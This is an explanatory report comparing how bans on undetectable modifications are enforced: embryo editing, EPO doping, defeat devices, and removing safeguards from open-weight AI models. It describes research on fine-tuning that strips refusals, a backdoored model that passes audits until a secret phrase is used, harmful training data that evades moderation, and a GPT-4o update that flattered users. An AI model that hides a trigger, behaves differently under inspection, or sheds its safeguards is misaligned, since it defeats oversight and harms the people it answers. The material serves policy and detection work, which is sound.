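# Enforcing bans on modifications that leave no detectable trace

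## What makes a prohibited change hard to detect

Some laws and sporting rules prohibit changes that are hard to see once made. An edited embryo can grow into a child who looks like any other, and a car whose software switches off its emission controls drives normally. To enforce such a ban, an inspector needs a trace, meaning any evidence of the change in the object, its behaviour, or the people, records and supplies involved in making it. Anti-doping bodies and vehicle regulators have worked on this problem for decades. It now also arises with open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, run and alter on a private computer.

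### Four cases

Germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo in a way that later generations can inherit. Germany, Canada and Australia prohibit it by statute, and most European Union countries have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a treaty on human rights and medicine that also prohibits it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024). *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a 2020 survey of policies in 96 countries, found that 75 prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permits it. Each country enforces its own ban. Some have a licensing body that inspects fertility clinics, and prosecutors bring the criminal cases. The best-known offender is the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited twins in 2018 and served three years in jail, according to Foong's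 *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2025).

Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that prompts the bone marrow to make red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. Endurance athletes therefore gain from injecting a synthetic version, which the World Anti-Doping Agency prohibits. Its use is hard to detect because the body makes its own EPO, so laboratories must distinguish the synthetic hormone from the natural one. The synthetic hormone also clears from the body within days, while the additional red cells last for weeks, so an athlete can still benefit after the hormone is gone.

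A defeat device is software or hardware that weakens a vehicle's emission controls. In the United States, the Clean Air Act prohibits manufacturers from fitting one and anyone from later selling or installing parts that bypass the controls. The Environmental Protection Agency enforces the Act, and California has its own regulator. European Union law also prohibits defeat devices, with some exceptions, and leaves enforcement to the national authorities that approve vehicle types for sale. The offender may be the manufacturer, as when Volkswagen used diesel software that recognised the official test. In aftermarket tampering, an owner or garage disables the controls after sale.

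The last case is an open-weight model whose safeguards somebody has removed. Developers build in safeguards so that a model refuses dangerous requests or is unable to help with them. The rules here cover much less. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, but the July 2026 text still listed the section as prospective, meaning not yet in force. The section covers one harmful use and does not mention safeguards. Otherwise much depends on model hubs, the websites where people publish and download models. The largest, Hugging Face, prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that a model without safeguards was not necessarily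 designed for any of those purposes. In October 2026 the company took down one altered model that its maker had marketed for offensive hacking, but it left up others with similar descriptions and did not answer questions about the difference.

### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a program shows the model a great deal of text and adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model predicts the text better. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. It changes the original weights θ to θ + Δθ, with Δθ chosen to make the answers in the examples more probable. Companies and hobbyists routinely fine-tune models for ordinary reasons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,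 2026) mentions legal drafting, medical note-taking and minority languages.

Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by rewarding refusals and safe answers. This behavior is therefore stored in the weights, and more training can overwrite it. Many developers also run separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. These work while the developer runs the model on its own servers. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a person who runs the model at home can leave the filters out.

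*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) made the weakness of trained refusals widely known. The researchers wrote 330 harmful instructions across 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade the models' answers from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers with the worst grade. Using OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on ten harmful examples and raised its rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for less than $0.20. On the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples raised the rate from 0.3% to 50%, and fifty raised it to about 80%.

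The same researchers then fine-tuned both models on harmless data. After one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Two other harmless datasets had similar effects. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its earlier safety training, or that training it to be more helpful conflicts with training it to be harmless. This makes enforcement harder, because someone who only wanted a better chatbot may have weakened a model's safeguards unintentionally.

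Removal has since become easier. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defences, cites a later method that needs a single prompt and leaves the model as useful as before. Other methods need no training examples of this kind, and free software has automated them. In May 2026 the Financial Times used one such tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. The newspaper's report, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), gives examples of harmful answers but no overall rate, so it is better evidence that removal is easy than that it is complete. The newspaper and the safety group Alice also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3. Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing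 all open models".

Unlike adding a dangerous capability, removing refusals teaches a model nothing new and only exposes what it had already learned. For example, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) gave its open-weight model GLM-5.3 its hacking ability before release, by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, then got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). With the restrictions removed, Stokel-Walker reports, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. Its success rate at writing exploits for known browser vulnerabilities was 12%. Removing safeguards affects the model's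 willingness, which the compliance rate measures. Raising the exploit success rate, which measures ability, would usually take suitable data, computing power and skilled people, all of which leave more for an investigator to find.

### Where a trace can lie

Whether an inspector can detect a change depends on what they have access to and what baseline they have for comparison, though people often call a change "undetectable" without saying by whom. This is true whether the inspector looks for a trace in the object, in its behaviour or in the process that made it.

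A laboratory that finds an unusual variant in a child's genome cannot tell from that genome alone whether the variant was inherited, arose by chance or was edited in. The parents' genomes supply a baseline that lets the laboratory rule inheritance in or out, but a variant that neither parent has could still have arisen by chance, since every child carries dozens of new mutations. In sport, the athlete biological passport uses the athlete's own earlier blood values as the baseline. For an AI model, the natural baseline is the original set of weights. An inspector who has both sets of weights can compare them and see at once that something has been changed, but not what the change does. An inspector who does not know which model to compare with needs a provenance test, which checks whether one model derives from another. Bengio and colleagues describe such tests as work in progress.

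A model's behaviour can mislead an inspector even if they can ask it anything. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to drop its safeguards only when a secret phrase appeared in the request. On their standard set of harmful instructions, it had a harmfulness rate of 4.2%, close to the original model's 1.8%. Adding the phrase raised the rate to 63.3%. An auditor asking the usual questions would probably have passed this model unless they knew the phrase, which would have exposed it within minutes. Volkswagen's software similarly behaved differently in tests than on the road.

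The process that made a change is sometimes easier to inspect than the result. To fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi and colleagues had to upload their training examples to OpenAI, so the company held the evidence. OpenAI's checks flagged none of the 100 harmful examples in the largest set, but GPT-4 flagged all 100 when the researchers asked it to grade them. A second set of ten examples contained nothing overtly harmful, yet it weakened the safeguards almost as much and got past every checker the researchers tried, including GPT-4. Somebody who fine-tunes an open-weight model at home uploads nothing, so the evidence of the process stays on their own computer unless they bought computing time, asked for help or published the result.

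### Sensitivity and specificity

A test's sensitivity is the share of real violations it flags, and its specificity is the share of innocent cases it leaves unflagged. On the 100 harmful instructions in the experiment just described, three moderation tools available at the time had sensitivities of 17%, 6% and 4%, compared with 100% for GPT-4. These figures don't show specificity, which the researchers would have had to measure on harmless training data.

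A test with high sensitivity and specificity can still produce mostly false accusations if violations are rare. If a hub hosts 10,000 fine-tuned models and 100 of them have had their safeguards deliberately removed, a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 90 of those 100, along with 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 15% of the flagged models are then real violations. Raising the specificity to 99.9% reduces the false alarms to about ten and raises the share of real violations to 90%. That specificity is hard to reach with a test that relies on refusals alone, because harmless fine-tuning also makes some models refuse less often.

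### How the cases differ

An enforcement method that works for one of these bans may fail for another, even when the changes are equally hard to detect. The bans differ in how many people could break them, how much the change costs, whether copies spread and whether anyone can reverse the harm.

| Case | Who can make the change | What it takes | Do copies spread? | Can the harm be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
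| Edited embryo | Few people, with embryology skills | A laboratory, a clinic and willing parents | Only by inheritance | No |
| EPO | Any athlete with a supplier | A course of injections | No | Largely: the effect fades and officials can annul results |
| Defeat device | Manufacturers; after sale, garages and owners | Engineering work, or a bought part or program | Yes, across a model range or through software sales | Partly: a repair stops further pollution only |
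| Safeguard removal | Anyone able to run the model and a free tool | Minutes to hours, at little or no cost | Yes, without limit | No, once others hold copies |

Embryo editing and safeguard removal are at opposite ends of the first two columns. An embryo editor needs premises and colleagues, and a regulator can watch a limited number of clinics. Regulators have no comparable place to watch for altered models. Most people who use these models do not need to alter them themselves. The maker of the tool that the Financial Times tried told the newspaper that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. If the maker's figures are right, each altered model was downloaded about 3,700 times on average. According to Stokel-Walker, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had labels indicating removed safeguards in July 2026. A regulator therefore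 has far fewer publishers to pursue than users, although the labels reveal only the publishers who disclose what they did.

Nobody can recall a genetic edit from a living person or a model's weights once they are released. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, oppose heritable editing for at least the next ten years, partly because unintended genetic changes could affect future generations. According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, developers who release a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor its use, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. OpenAI restored the previous version of its closed model GPT-4o after users found that an update flattered them and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading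 more than three million times a month. Hubs can still delete an altered model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere.

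## Deciding what the ban covers

A legislature that wants to stop a hidden modification can ban the act of making it, the modified product itself, or the possession, supply or use of that product. Laws often combine several of these bans, and each requires enforcers to prove something different.

| The ban covers | What an enforcer must prove | Where the evidence usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Making the change | Who made it, and that they used a prohibited method or had a prohibited aim | Workplaces, computers, colleagues, purchases |
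| The product | That the thing has the prohibited property, whoever gave it that property | The thing itself |
| Possession | That a person controlled the thing and, usually, knew what it was | Homes and devices |
| Supply | That a person sold, gave or offered it to somebody | Advertisements, uploads, payments, customers |
| Use | That a person used it for a prohibited end | Victims, outputs, logs |

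The World Anti-Doping Code includes a ban on the product. A prohibited substance in an athlete's sample is a violation in itself, so officials need not show how it got there. Such a rule depends on a laboratory test that can detect the substance. A ban on making the change can succeed without a test, for example if a colleague testifies that a clinic edited an embryo, but investigators must first find a witness. Suppliers are easier to find because they have to reach customers, though a supply ban misses anyone who alters an AI model at home and keeps it. A ban on use often adds little because the harmful act is already a crime, as poisoning somebody is, with or without advice from an AI model.

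Drafters also have to define the banned change, which they can do by method, such as genome editing, or by effect, such as tolerance to a herbicide. In 2001 the European Union defined its rules on modified crops mainly by method, and it has since had to rewrite them.

### Gene-edited crops in the European Union

Directive 2001/18/EC, the EU's main law on genetically modified organisms, requires breeders to obtain authorisation before they release or sell a genetically modified plant. Whether this requirement applies depends largely on how the breeder made the plant. The Directive exempts plants produced by using radiation to cause random mutations, for example, which breeders have long done. Applicants must supply a method for detecting, identifying and quantifying the modification, which inspectors can then use to check shipments. This works for transgenic crops, which carry DNA from a species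 they could not breed with, because a laboratory can search for the foreign DNA.

In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover mutagenesis techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. Genome editing therefore fell under the Directive, even when a breeder changed a single letter of DNA. A laboratory can find that letter but cannot tell whether editing, conventional breeding or chance put it there, so breeders could not supply the required identification method. Molitorisová and Hubar-Kołodziejczyk, in Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), call the result a "regulatory limbo" in which authorisation was impossible in practice. The requirement also gave inspectors no means of catching breeders who did not apply for permission.

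In 2019, national governments asked the European Commission for a study, which it published in 2021. The Commission proposed new rules in 2023, which led to Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the old rules.

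The Regulation covers two techniques. Targeted mutagenesis changes DNA at chosen places. Cisgenesis inserts DNA from the breeders' gene pool, meaning the plant's own species and others that breeders can cross with it. Transgenic plants stay under the old law. An edited plant belongs to category 1, and escapes the rules on genetically modified organisms, if it contains no DNA from outside the gene pool and meets these criteria:

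- Each substitution or insertion made by targeted mutagenesis involves no more than 20 nucleotides (DNA letters). Deletions can be of any length.
- No protein-coding sequence has more than three of these changes. Changes in regulatory sequences, and in introns (stretches that the cell cuts out before it makes the protein), do not count towards the three.
- Cisgenesis may insert or substitute continuous sequences from the gene pool. Breeders may also invert or move continuous stretches of the plant's own DNA. The result must either match a combination that already occurs in the gene pool or leave the plant's own genes uninterrupted.
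- The plant has no more than 20 changes of all kinds per copy of its genome. A potato, with four copies, can therefore have up to 80.
- The intended traits do not include tolerance to herbicides or production of a known insecticidal substance.

All other edited plants are in category 2 and still need authorisation. Applicants must provide an analytical method for them, but regulators can relax the method's performance requirements if the edit does not distinguish the plant from conventional ones.

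Category 1 plants need no detection method. Before releasing or selling one, the breeder must obtain a decision that it qualifies for the category. The breeder submits DNA sequence data, an account of the techniques, and a declaration about the intended traits with supporting scientific evidence. A national authority checks requests made before field trials, and the European Food Safety Authority checks those made before sale. Each has 30 working days, and neither assesses the plant's risks. The Commission lists the approved plants in a public database. Anyone who passes on their seed or other reproductive material must label it "NGT-1" and add the plants' identification numbers, but food made from them needs no such label. Offspring from ordinary breeding keep their parents' status, but a breeder who edits the plant again needs a new decision.

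This system relies on paperwork for evidence, because an inspector who finds an unlabelled plant with a small edit still cannot prove from its DNA that anybody edited it. Molitorisová and Hubar-Kołodziejczyk doubt that authorities can enforce labelling effectively, particularly for imports from countries without similar rules. One remaining prohibition, which bars organic farmers from using category 1 plants, depends mainly on these records. The Regulation does not treat the accidental or technically unavoidable presence of such plants as a breach, so an organic farmer who avoids seed labelled NGT-1 is not liable for pollen from a neighbour's field.

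### Was the old crop rule unenforceable or unnecessary?

The European Parliament and Council give two reasons in the Regulation's preamble for changing the rules on edited plants. They call the old law "difficult to implement and enforce" for these plants, and they cite the Commission's finding that its requirements could be disproportionate, given the evidence already available on safety.

The exclusions suggest that risk mattered more than enforceability. A plant that tolerates a herbicide because of one small edit can be just as hard to identify as any other edited plant, yet it still needs authorisation because lawmakers were concerned about resistant weeds and heavier spraying. If enforceability had decided the matter, they would have exempted this plant too. They also kept certain rearrangements of genes in category 2 because the European Food Safety Authority had concluded that these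 could bring new hazards. Verfassungsblog's article supports this reading, noting that the old rules let breeders irradiate plants without authorisation although irradiation was no safer than editing. But it argues that the new limits rest on a thin scientific basis.

The detection problem still mattered, since it made the old law unworkable for people who tried to follow it. Waiting for better tests would probably not have helped. Molitorisová and Hubar-Kołodziejczyk consider sequencing samples from every seed lot and storing the results in a giant database, but they reject the idea as too costly, and probably futile because plant genomes mutate all the time.

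A small edit to a crop is hard to identify because nature or ordinary breeding could have produced the same DNA, and lawmakers consider it comparably safe for the same reason. A change to an AI model can be hard to detect without being safe, because the altered model may behave like the original in everyday use and still explain how to make a poison when asked. The crop case is therefore a poor argument for abandoning a ban on safeguard removal merely because removal is hard to detect, but a better argument against making legal approval depend on a test that nobody can supply.

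### The UK offence of making an image generator

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines the prohibited change by its purpose. In England and Wales, it is an offence to make or adapt "a thing" for use in creating, or facilitating the creation of, child sexual abuse images. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing, which the Act calls a "CSA image-generator". The next two sections do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so a model's weights qualify.

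Creating abuse images of children was already illegal. But according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders were training ordinary models on abuse imagery, or on the likeness of a particular child, and selling the resulting models, which were not themselves illegal. Under section 72, a prosecutor must prove that somebody made or adapted the model to create such images, and that the defendant made, adapted, possessed or supplied it. The prosecutor does not have to show that the defendant produced any images.

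A person accused of possession or supply has a defence if they can prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the thing was. A person accused of possession also has a defence if they can prove that they received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Neither defence applies to making or adapting a generator. Directors and managers who consent to a company's offence are liable along with the company.

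An internet service that stores users' files is exempt if it did not know what a file was when the user uploaded it and promptly removes the file or blocks access once it knows. A model hub therefore has no duty under this section to search for generators. There are also defences for anyone acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator.

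Developers and child-protection groups may need to test whether a model can produce such images, but doing so could break the law. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, argued on the government's behalf that continuous testing is critical to safety standards. The Act therefore lets ministers make regulations that give a defence to testers authorised by the Secretary of State. A memorandum to the UK Parliament describes these testers as organisations with "a legitimate need to test" such technologies. Testers cannot use the defence until the regulations are in place and they have been authorised.

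The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, and its first provisions took effect on 29 June. Section 72 still had no start date in August 2026.

### Could the same wording cover safeguard removal?

Section 72 might reach beyond specialised generators, because "facilitating" is a broad word and the section does not require making abuse images to be a thing's only or main use. A prosecutor could argue that someone who stripped every restriction from an image model had adapted it for everything the restrictions prevented, including making abuse images. The defence would reply that "for use for" refers to a purpose, and that someone who wanted to draw battle scenes or adult nudes had a different one. The government's factsheet supports the defence, since it describes the targets as offenders who optimise models "specifically to enhance their ability" to create abuse material.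 A court would probably look for evidence of that purpose, such as the training images or the wording of an advertisement. Removing a language model's refusals is less likely to be covered, because such a model normally produces text.

Parliament could write a new offence with the same structure, covering any model whose safeguards somebody has removed. The ban on possession would cause the most trouble. A generator of child abuse images has no legitimate use outside testing and law enforcement, so a short list of permitted holders is enough. But people remove safeguards from language models for many reasons, including security testing, fiction writing and irritation at refusals of harmless questions. Download figures do not show which reason applies. People may have downloaded such models millions of times, so a possession offence would create a very large number of potential defendants.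 Some people would also possess a model whose safeguards they had weakened by accident.

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* offers another model. It bans making, adapting or supplying "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images of real people, but not possessing the tools. The offence applies if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use, so a prosecutor does not have to prove what the defendant intended. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making such images without consent. The maximum sentence is three years, compared with five under section 72. The section has been in force since 29 June 2026, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on it in October.

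Someone who removed an image model's safeguards and then published it would struggle to show that they had taken all reasonable steps. But the prosecutor would first have to prove that they supplied the model as a nudification tool, and a general-purpose model with a neutral description might not meet that test. An offence built like section 99 still suits open-weight models better than one built like section 72, because much of the evidence is in a public upload and its description, and the police do not need to search the computers of people who only downloaded the model. The main weakness of an offence like section 99 is that a careful publisher can describe the same weights as a research tool.

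### When the EU AI Act treats a modifier as a provider

The EU AI Act places duties on "providers", broadly the people or companies that develop an AI system or model and put it on the market. Someone who modifies another company's product can also become a provider, but the Act does not make removing safeguards an offence.

For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to anyone who makes a "substantial modification". A 2026 amendment postponed some of the main duties for these systems to December 2027 at the earliest. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), retraining counts as substantial only if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company could steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, and argue that the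 modification was not substantial even if the effect was the same. Article 25 will not cover most altered chatbots, because a system's risk category depends largely on its intended use.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reads two of the Act's provisions as support for treating anyone who markets a modified model as a provider. But the Act does not clearly define a model, so it is unclear when a modified model counts as new. When fine-tuning does trigger a provider's duties, Recital 109 limits them to the changes, as *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) discusses.

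The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models add an indicative numerical test, under which a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third as many computing operations as the original model's training. If the modifier does not know the training figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

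A standard estimate shows how far safeguard removal is from this threshold. Training takes about six operations per parameter (each of the numbers that make up the weights) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on one million tokens therefore takes about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁶ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ operations.

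A third of 10²⁵ is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is about eight million times more. Even a third of 10²³ is about 80,000 times more.

The result would be similar for a smaller or larger model if the modifier knows the original figure. The number of parameters is the same in the original training and in ordinary fine-tuning, so it cancels out, and a modifier crosses the threshold only by using a third as many tokens as the developer did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means five trillion. Qi and colleagues weakened Llama-2's safeguards with ten examples, which contain far fewer than a million tokens. A modifier who crossed the threshold would take on duties such as documenting the modification, but could still publish the model after meeting them.

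The compute test measures the size of a change, which is a poor guide to its effect. The crop regulation also has size limits, but its list of excluded traits includes herbicide tolerance, however small the edit. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, similarly propose combining a compute threshold for AI models with a check on whether the modification introduces or increases a risk. One policy option in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) is to require original developers to restrict fine-tuning that would degrade safeguards. This requirement would do little to prevent such fine-tuning of weights that people have already downloaded.

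A rule based on effect could cover a safeguard removal that takes ten minutes on an ordinary computer. To apply it, a regulator would have to choose the requests a model should refuse, measure how often the model refuses them before and after the change, and decide how large a drop counts. The regulator would also have to publish that threshold, or people who fine-tune models for ordinary purposes could not tell whether the rule applied to them.

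## Looking for the change in a genome or a model's weights

The most direct way to enforce a ban on a hidden change is to examine the genome or model itself. A laboratory can read a genome's DNA and look for sequences that are unlikely to have arisen naturally. An inspector can compare an AI model's weights or answers with those of a known original.

### Inserted genes and small edits

A gene from another species is fairly easy to find. *Detecting Genetic Engineering with a Knowledge-Rich DNA Sequence Classifier* (Ge, 2020) describes software that finds such genes by elimination. A sequencing machine reads the sample as fragments of about 300 letters. The software works out which species the sample comes from and discards every fragment that matches that species' reference genome. Fragments of an inserted gene remain because nothing in the reference genome matches them. The software then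 joins up the remaining fragments and searches public databases for their origin.

A fragment with one changed letter still matches the reference at 299 of its 300 positions, so the software may well discard it with the rest. Keeping all such fragments would not help much, because members of a species naturally differ from one another. Two common laboratory strains of baker's yeast differ by more than 100 whole genes, although nobody engineered either. Older engineering methods tended to leave "scars", characteristic sequences on either side of the change, but newer methods can avoid them.

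The largest effort to detect engineered DNA was a US programme called Finding Engineering-Linked Indicators (FELIX). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started it in June 2018. IARPA's programme page, *FELIX*, lists six main research teams. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, led the testing. It worked with two partners to make nearly 200 sample organisms, with changes ranging from large insertions to single letters of DNA. The teams received these mixed with unmodified organisms whose genomes were in no database, and weren't told which were which. IARPA wanted tools that flagged 90% of engineered organisms and no more than 1% of natural ones. By the end, individual computer models flagged 55% to 70% of the engineered organisms. A combination of models flagged only about 72%, though it met the 1% limit for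 natural ones.

Ge's results from an early round show how much depends on the type of change. The round had 50 yeast samples, 35 of them engineered. The software raised no false alarms on the 15 natural samples and caught 28 of the engineered ones:

| Change in the sample | Samples | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign DNA inserted, with or without other changes | 18 | 18 |
| Deletion only | 6 | 4 |
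| Deletion and rearrangement of the yeast's own genes | 3 | 2 |
| Small edit only | 8 | 4 |

The groups are small, so the percentages are rough, but all seven misses were samples without foreign DNA. Ge concludes that some of the small edits may be "fundamentally impossible to distinguish from natural variations", because the same sequence could occur in the wild.

Ge's software was part of a larger system called GUARDIAN. *Ensemble Detection of DNA Engineering Signatures* (Adler, Bader and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of GUARDIAN on 100 blinded samples of bacteria, fungi, plants and viruses, 60 of which contained inserted DNA. GUARDIAN runs several detection programs, some looking for sequences that are unusual for the species and some for sequences that engineers often use. Counting a sample as engineered if any one program flagged it gave a specificity of only 28%. Requiring two programs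 to flag the same stretch of DNA raised specificity to 95%, with a sensitivity of 62%. Human experts who reviewed the raw results had slightly higher sensitivity (65%) but lower specificity (80%), and they took five days instead of two hours.

Most of the inserts that GUARDIAN missed were short. It detected 84% of inserts longer than 1,000 letters, roughly the length of an average bacterial gene. Some samples also had small edits or deletions, but Adler and colleagues left these out of the analysis because GUARDIAN distinguished them from natural variation less consistently. The published figures therefore cover only the changes that are easier to detect.

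Adler and colleagues suggest that software could look at a small edit's surroundings, for example whether it lies near a sequence that an editing enzyme needs in order to cut. This would be weak evidence on its own. The most widely used enzyme needs two adjacent Gs, which occur by chance on one strand or the other about once in every eight letters, so most natural mutations are near such a site too. Better reference data might help more. All the FELIX teams had trouble with public databases that contained unlabelled engineered genomes, which led software to treat engineered sequences as natural.

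### What the parents' genomes add

A child usually has known parents, unlike yeast in a soil sample, so a laboratory can use the parents' genomes to set aside the millions of inherited variants and concentrate on the new ones.

Children always have some new genetic changes that they did not inherit from either parent. *The average individual genome*, a survey of nearly a million human genomes, includes 2,334 families in which researchers had sequenced a child and both parents. The children had an average of 61 small new changes, with a range of 30 to 113. About 57 were single-letter changes, three were short deletions and one was a short insertion. An editor would make the same kinds of change. A laboratory also can't spot an edit by counting changes, because the total rises by about one for each additional year of the father's age. The median child had only one new change in the protein-coding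 parts of the genome, and some had as many as six. A laboratory looking for an edited gene would therefore have a short list of candidates, but chance could explain each of them.

The evidence is much stronger if investigators already know which change to look for. According to *The impact of paternal age on new mutations and disease*, the average mutation rate is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per letter per generation. A child has two copies of almost every letter, so the chance of a new mutation at one chosen position is about

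2 × 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁸,

or one in 42 million. If a clinic's notes name a letter that it planned to change, and the child has exactly that change while neither parent does, coincidence is a poor explanation. Without the notes, nothing would single out that change from the child's other new ones.

Some edits would not appear on the list of new variants. Suppose a father has a disease-causing letter in one copy of a gene and the normal letter in the other. If an embryo inherits the faulty copy and a clinic corrects it, the child will seem to have inherited the healthy copy. A laboratory might suspect an edit if the neighbouring variants showed that this stretch of DNA came from the father's faulty copy. But the same pattern could arise naturally if the father's two copies exchanged a short piece of DNA when his sperm formed.

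Sequencing errors add to the difficulty. *Detection of Genetic Variants in Thai Population by Trio-Based Whole-Genome Sequencing Study* used standard software on 40 healthy families and reported an average of 675 "high confidence" possible new variants per child, about eleven times the figure in the larger survey. Most of these were probably errors, such as inherited variants that the software had missed in a parent. *Discovery of genomic variation across a generation* adds that the usual sequencing method, which reads short fragments, is accurate for single letters but less accurate for larger changes. A laboratory would need to confirm any suspicious variant by another method before anyone relied on it.

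### File hashes and weight differences

A computer can copy a model's many billions of weights exactly, without the mutations that occur in a genome, so a difference between two copies almost always means that somebody changed the weights.

The simplest way to find out whether a copy differs from the original is to compare their file hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the whole file, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. If the developer publishes the original's hash, anyone can check a copy against it within minutes. A model hub can also keep the hashes of altered models it has deleted and block anyone who uploads the identical files again.

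A hash can show that two files differ, but not by how much or what the difference does. Many people compress models to fit on smaller computers by storing each weight less precisely, and this changes the hash just as thoroughly as removing safeguards does. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that a hash also can't link an altered model to its original, because any change to the weights breaks the match.

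An inspector who has both sets of weights can go further by subtracting one from the other. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method that finds the main directions of the difference in each layer, which tend to correspond to behaviours the model acquired in fine-tuning. The researchers tested it on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a secret phrase, as in the model that Qi and colleagues trained. The method detected a median of 100% of the requests that used a backdoor, with few false alarms, by checking whether each request activated those directions. An inspector would not need to know the phrase, but someone would have to use it while the inspector was monitoring the model.

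Other methods try to describe in words what a fine-tune was for. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that researchers have tested these methods on different kinds of model and with different measures, so their results cannot be compared with those of *Watch the Weights*.

### Testing ancestry from the weights

Subtraction works when the inspector knows which original to use. If a publisher claims to have trained a model from scratch, the inspector first needs a provenance test to check whether it was derived from another model. Thakur and Khoury's test, the centred residual signature, requires both models' weights but doesn't require training data or running either model.

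The test relies on how language models are built. A model consists of a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the list of numbers it receives from the block below. In the simplest design, the block multiplies its input by a matrix W_in, applies a simple function and multiplies the result by a matrix W_out. The test then has five steps:

1. For each block, multiply the two matrices to get M = W_out W_in. This is a square matrix with d rows and d columns, where d is the length of the list that passes between blocks.
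2. Remove the part that trained models have in common. In all of them, M contains an unusually large multiple of the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remainder is R = M − (tr(M)/d) I, where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries of M.
3. Write the entries of R as one long list and scale it to length 1. This is the block's signature.
4. Compare the signatures of the two models. Identical signatures score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Pair up the blocks so that the total is as high as possible, and take the average.
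5. Score the original against several models of the same shape that other developers trained independently. Call the suspect model related only if its score is higher than all of theirs.

Thakur and Khoury tested the method on 52 pairs of small networks and 45 pairs of small language models, some related and some not. Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair, even after fine-tuning, compression or the deletion of many weights. Simpler comparisons of the raw weights did equally well on these pairs, but several failed when the researchers rearranged a model's internals without changing its answers. These rearrangements don't affect the signature because they cancel out in step 1.

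They also compared Meta's LLaMA-2 with ten public models of the same shape. Two ordinary fine-tunes scored 0.995 and 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on computer code, scored 0.336. None of the seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004.

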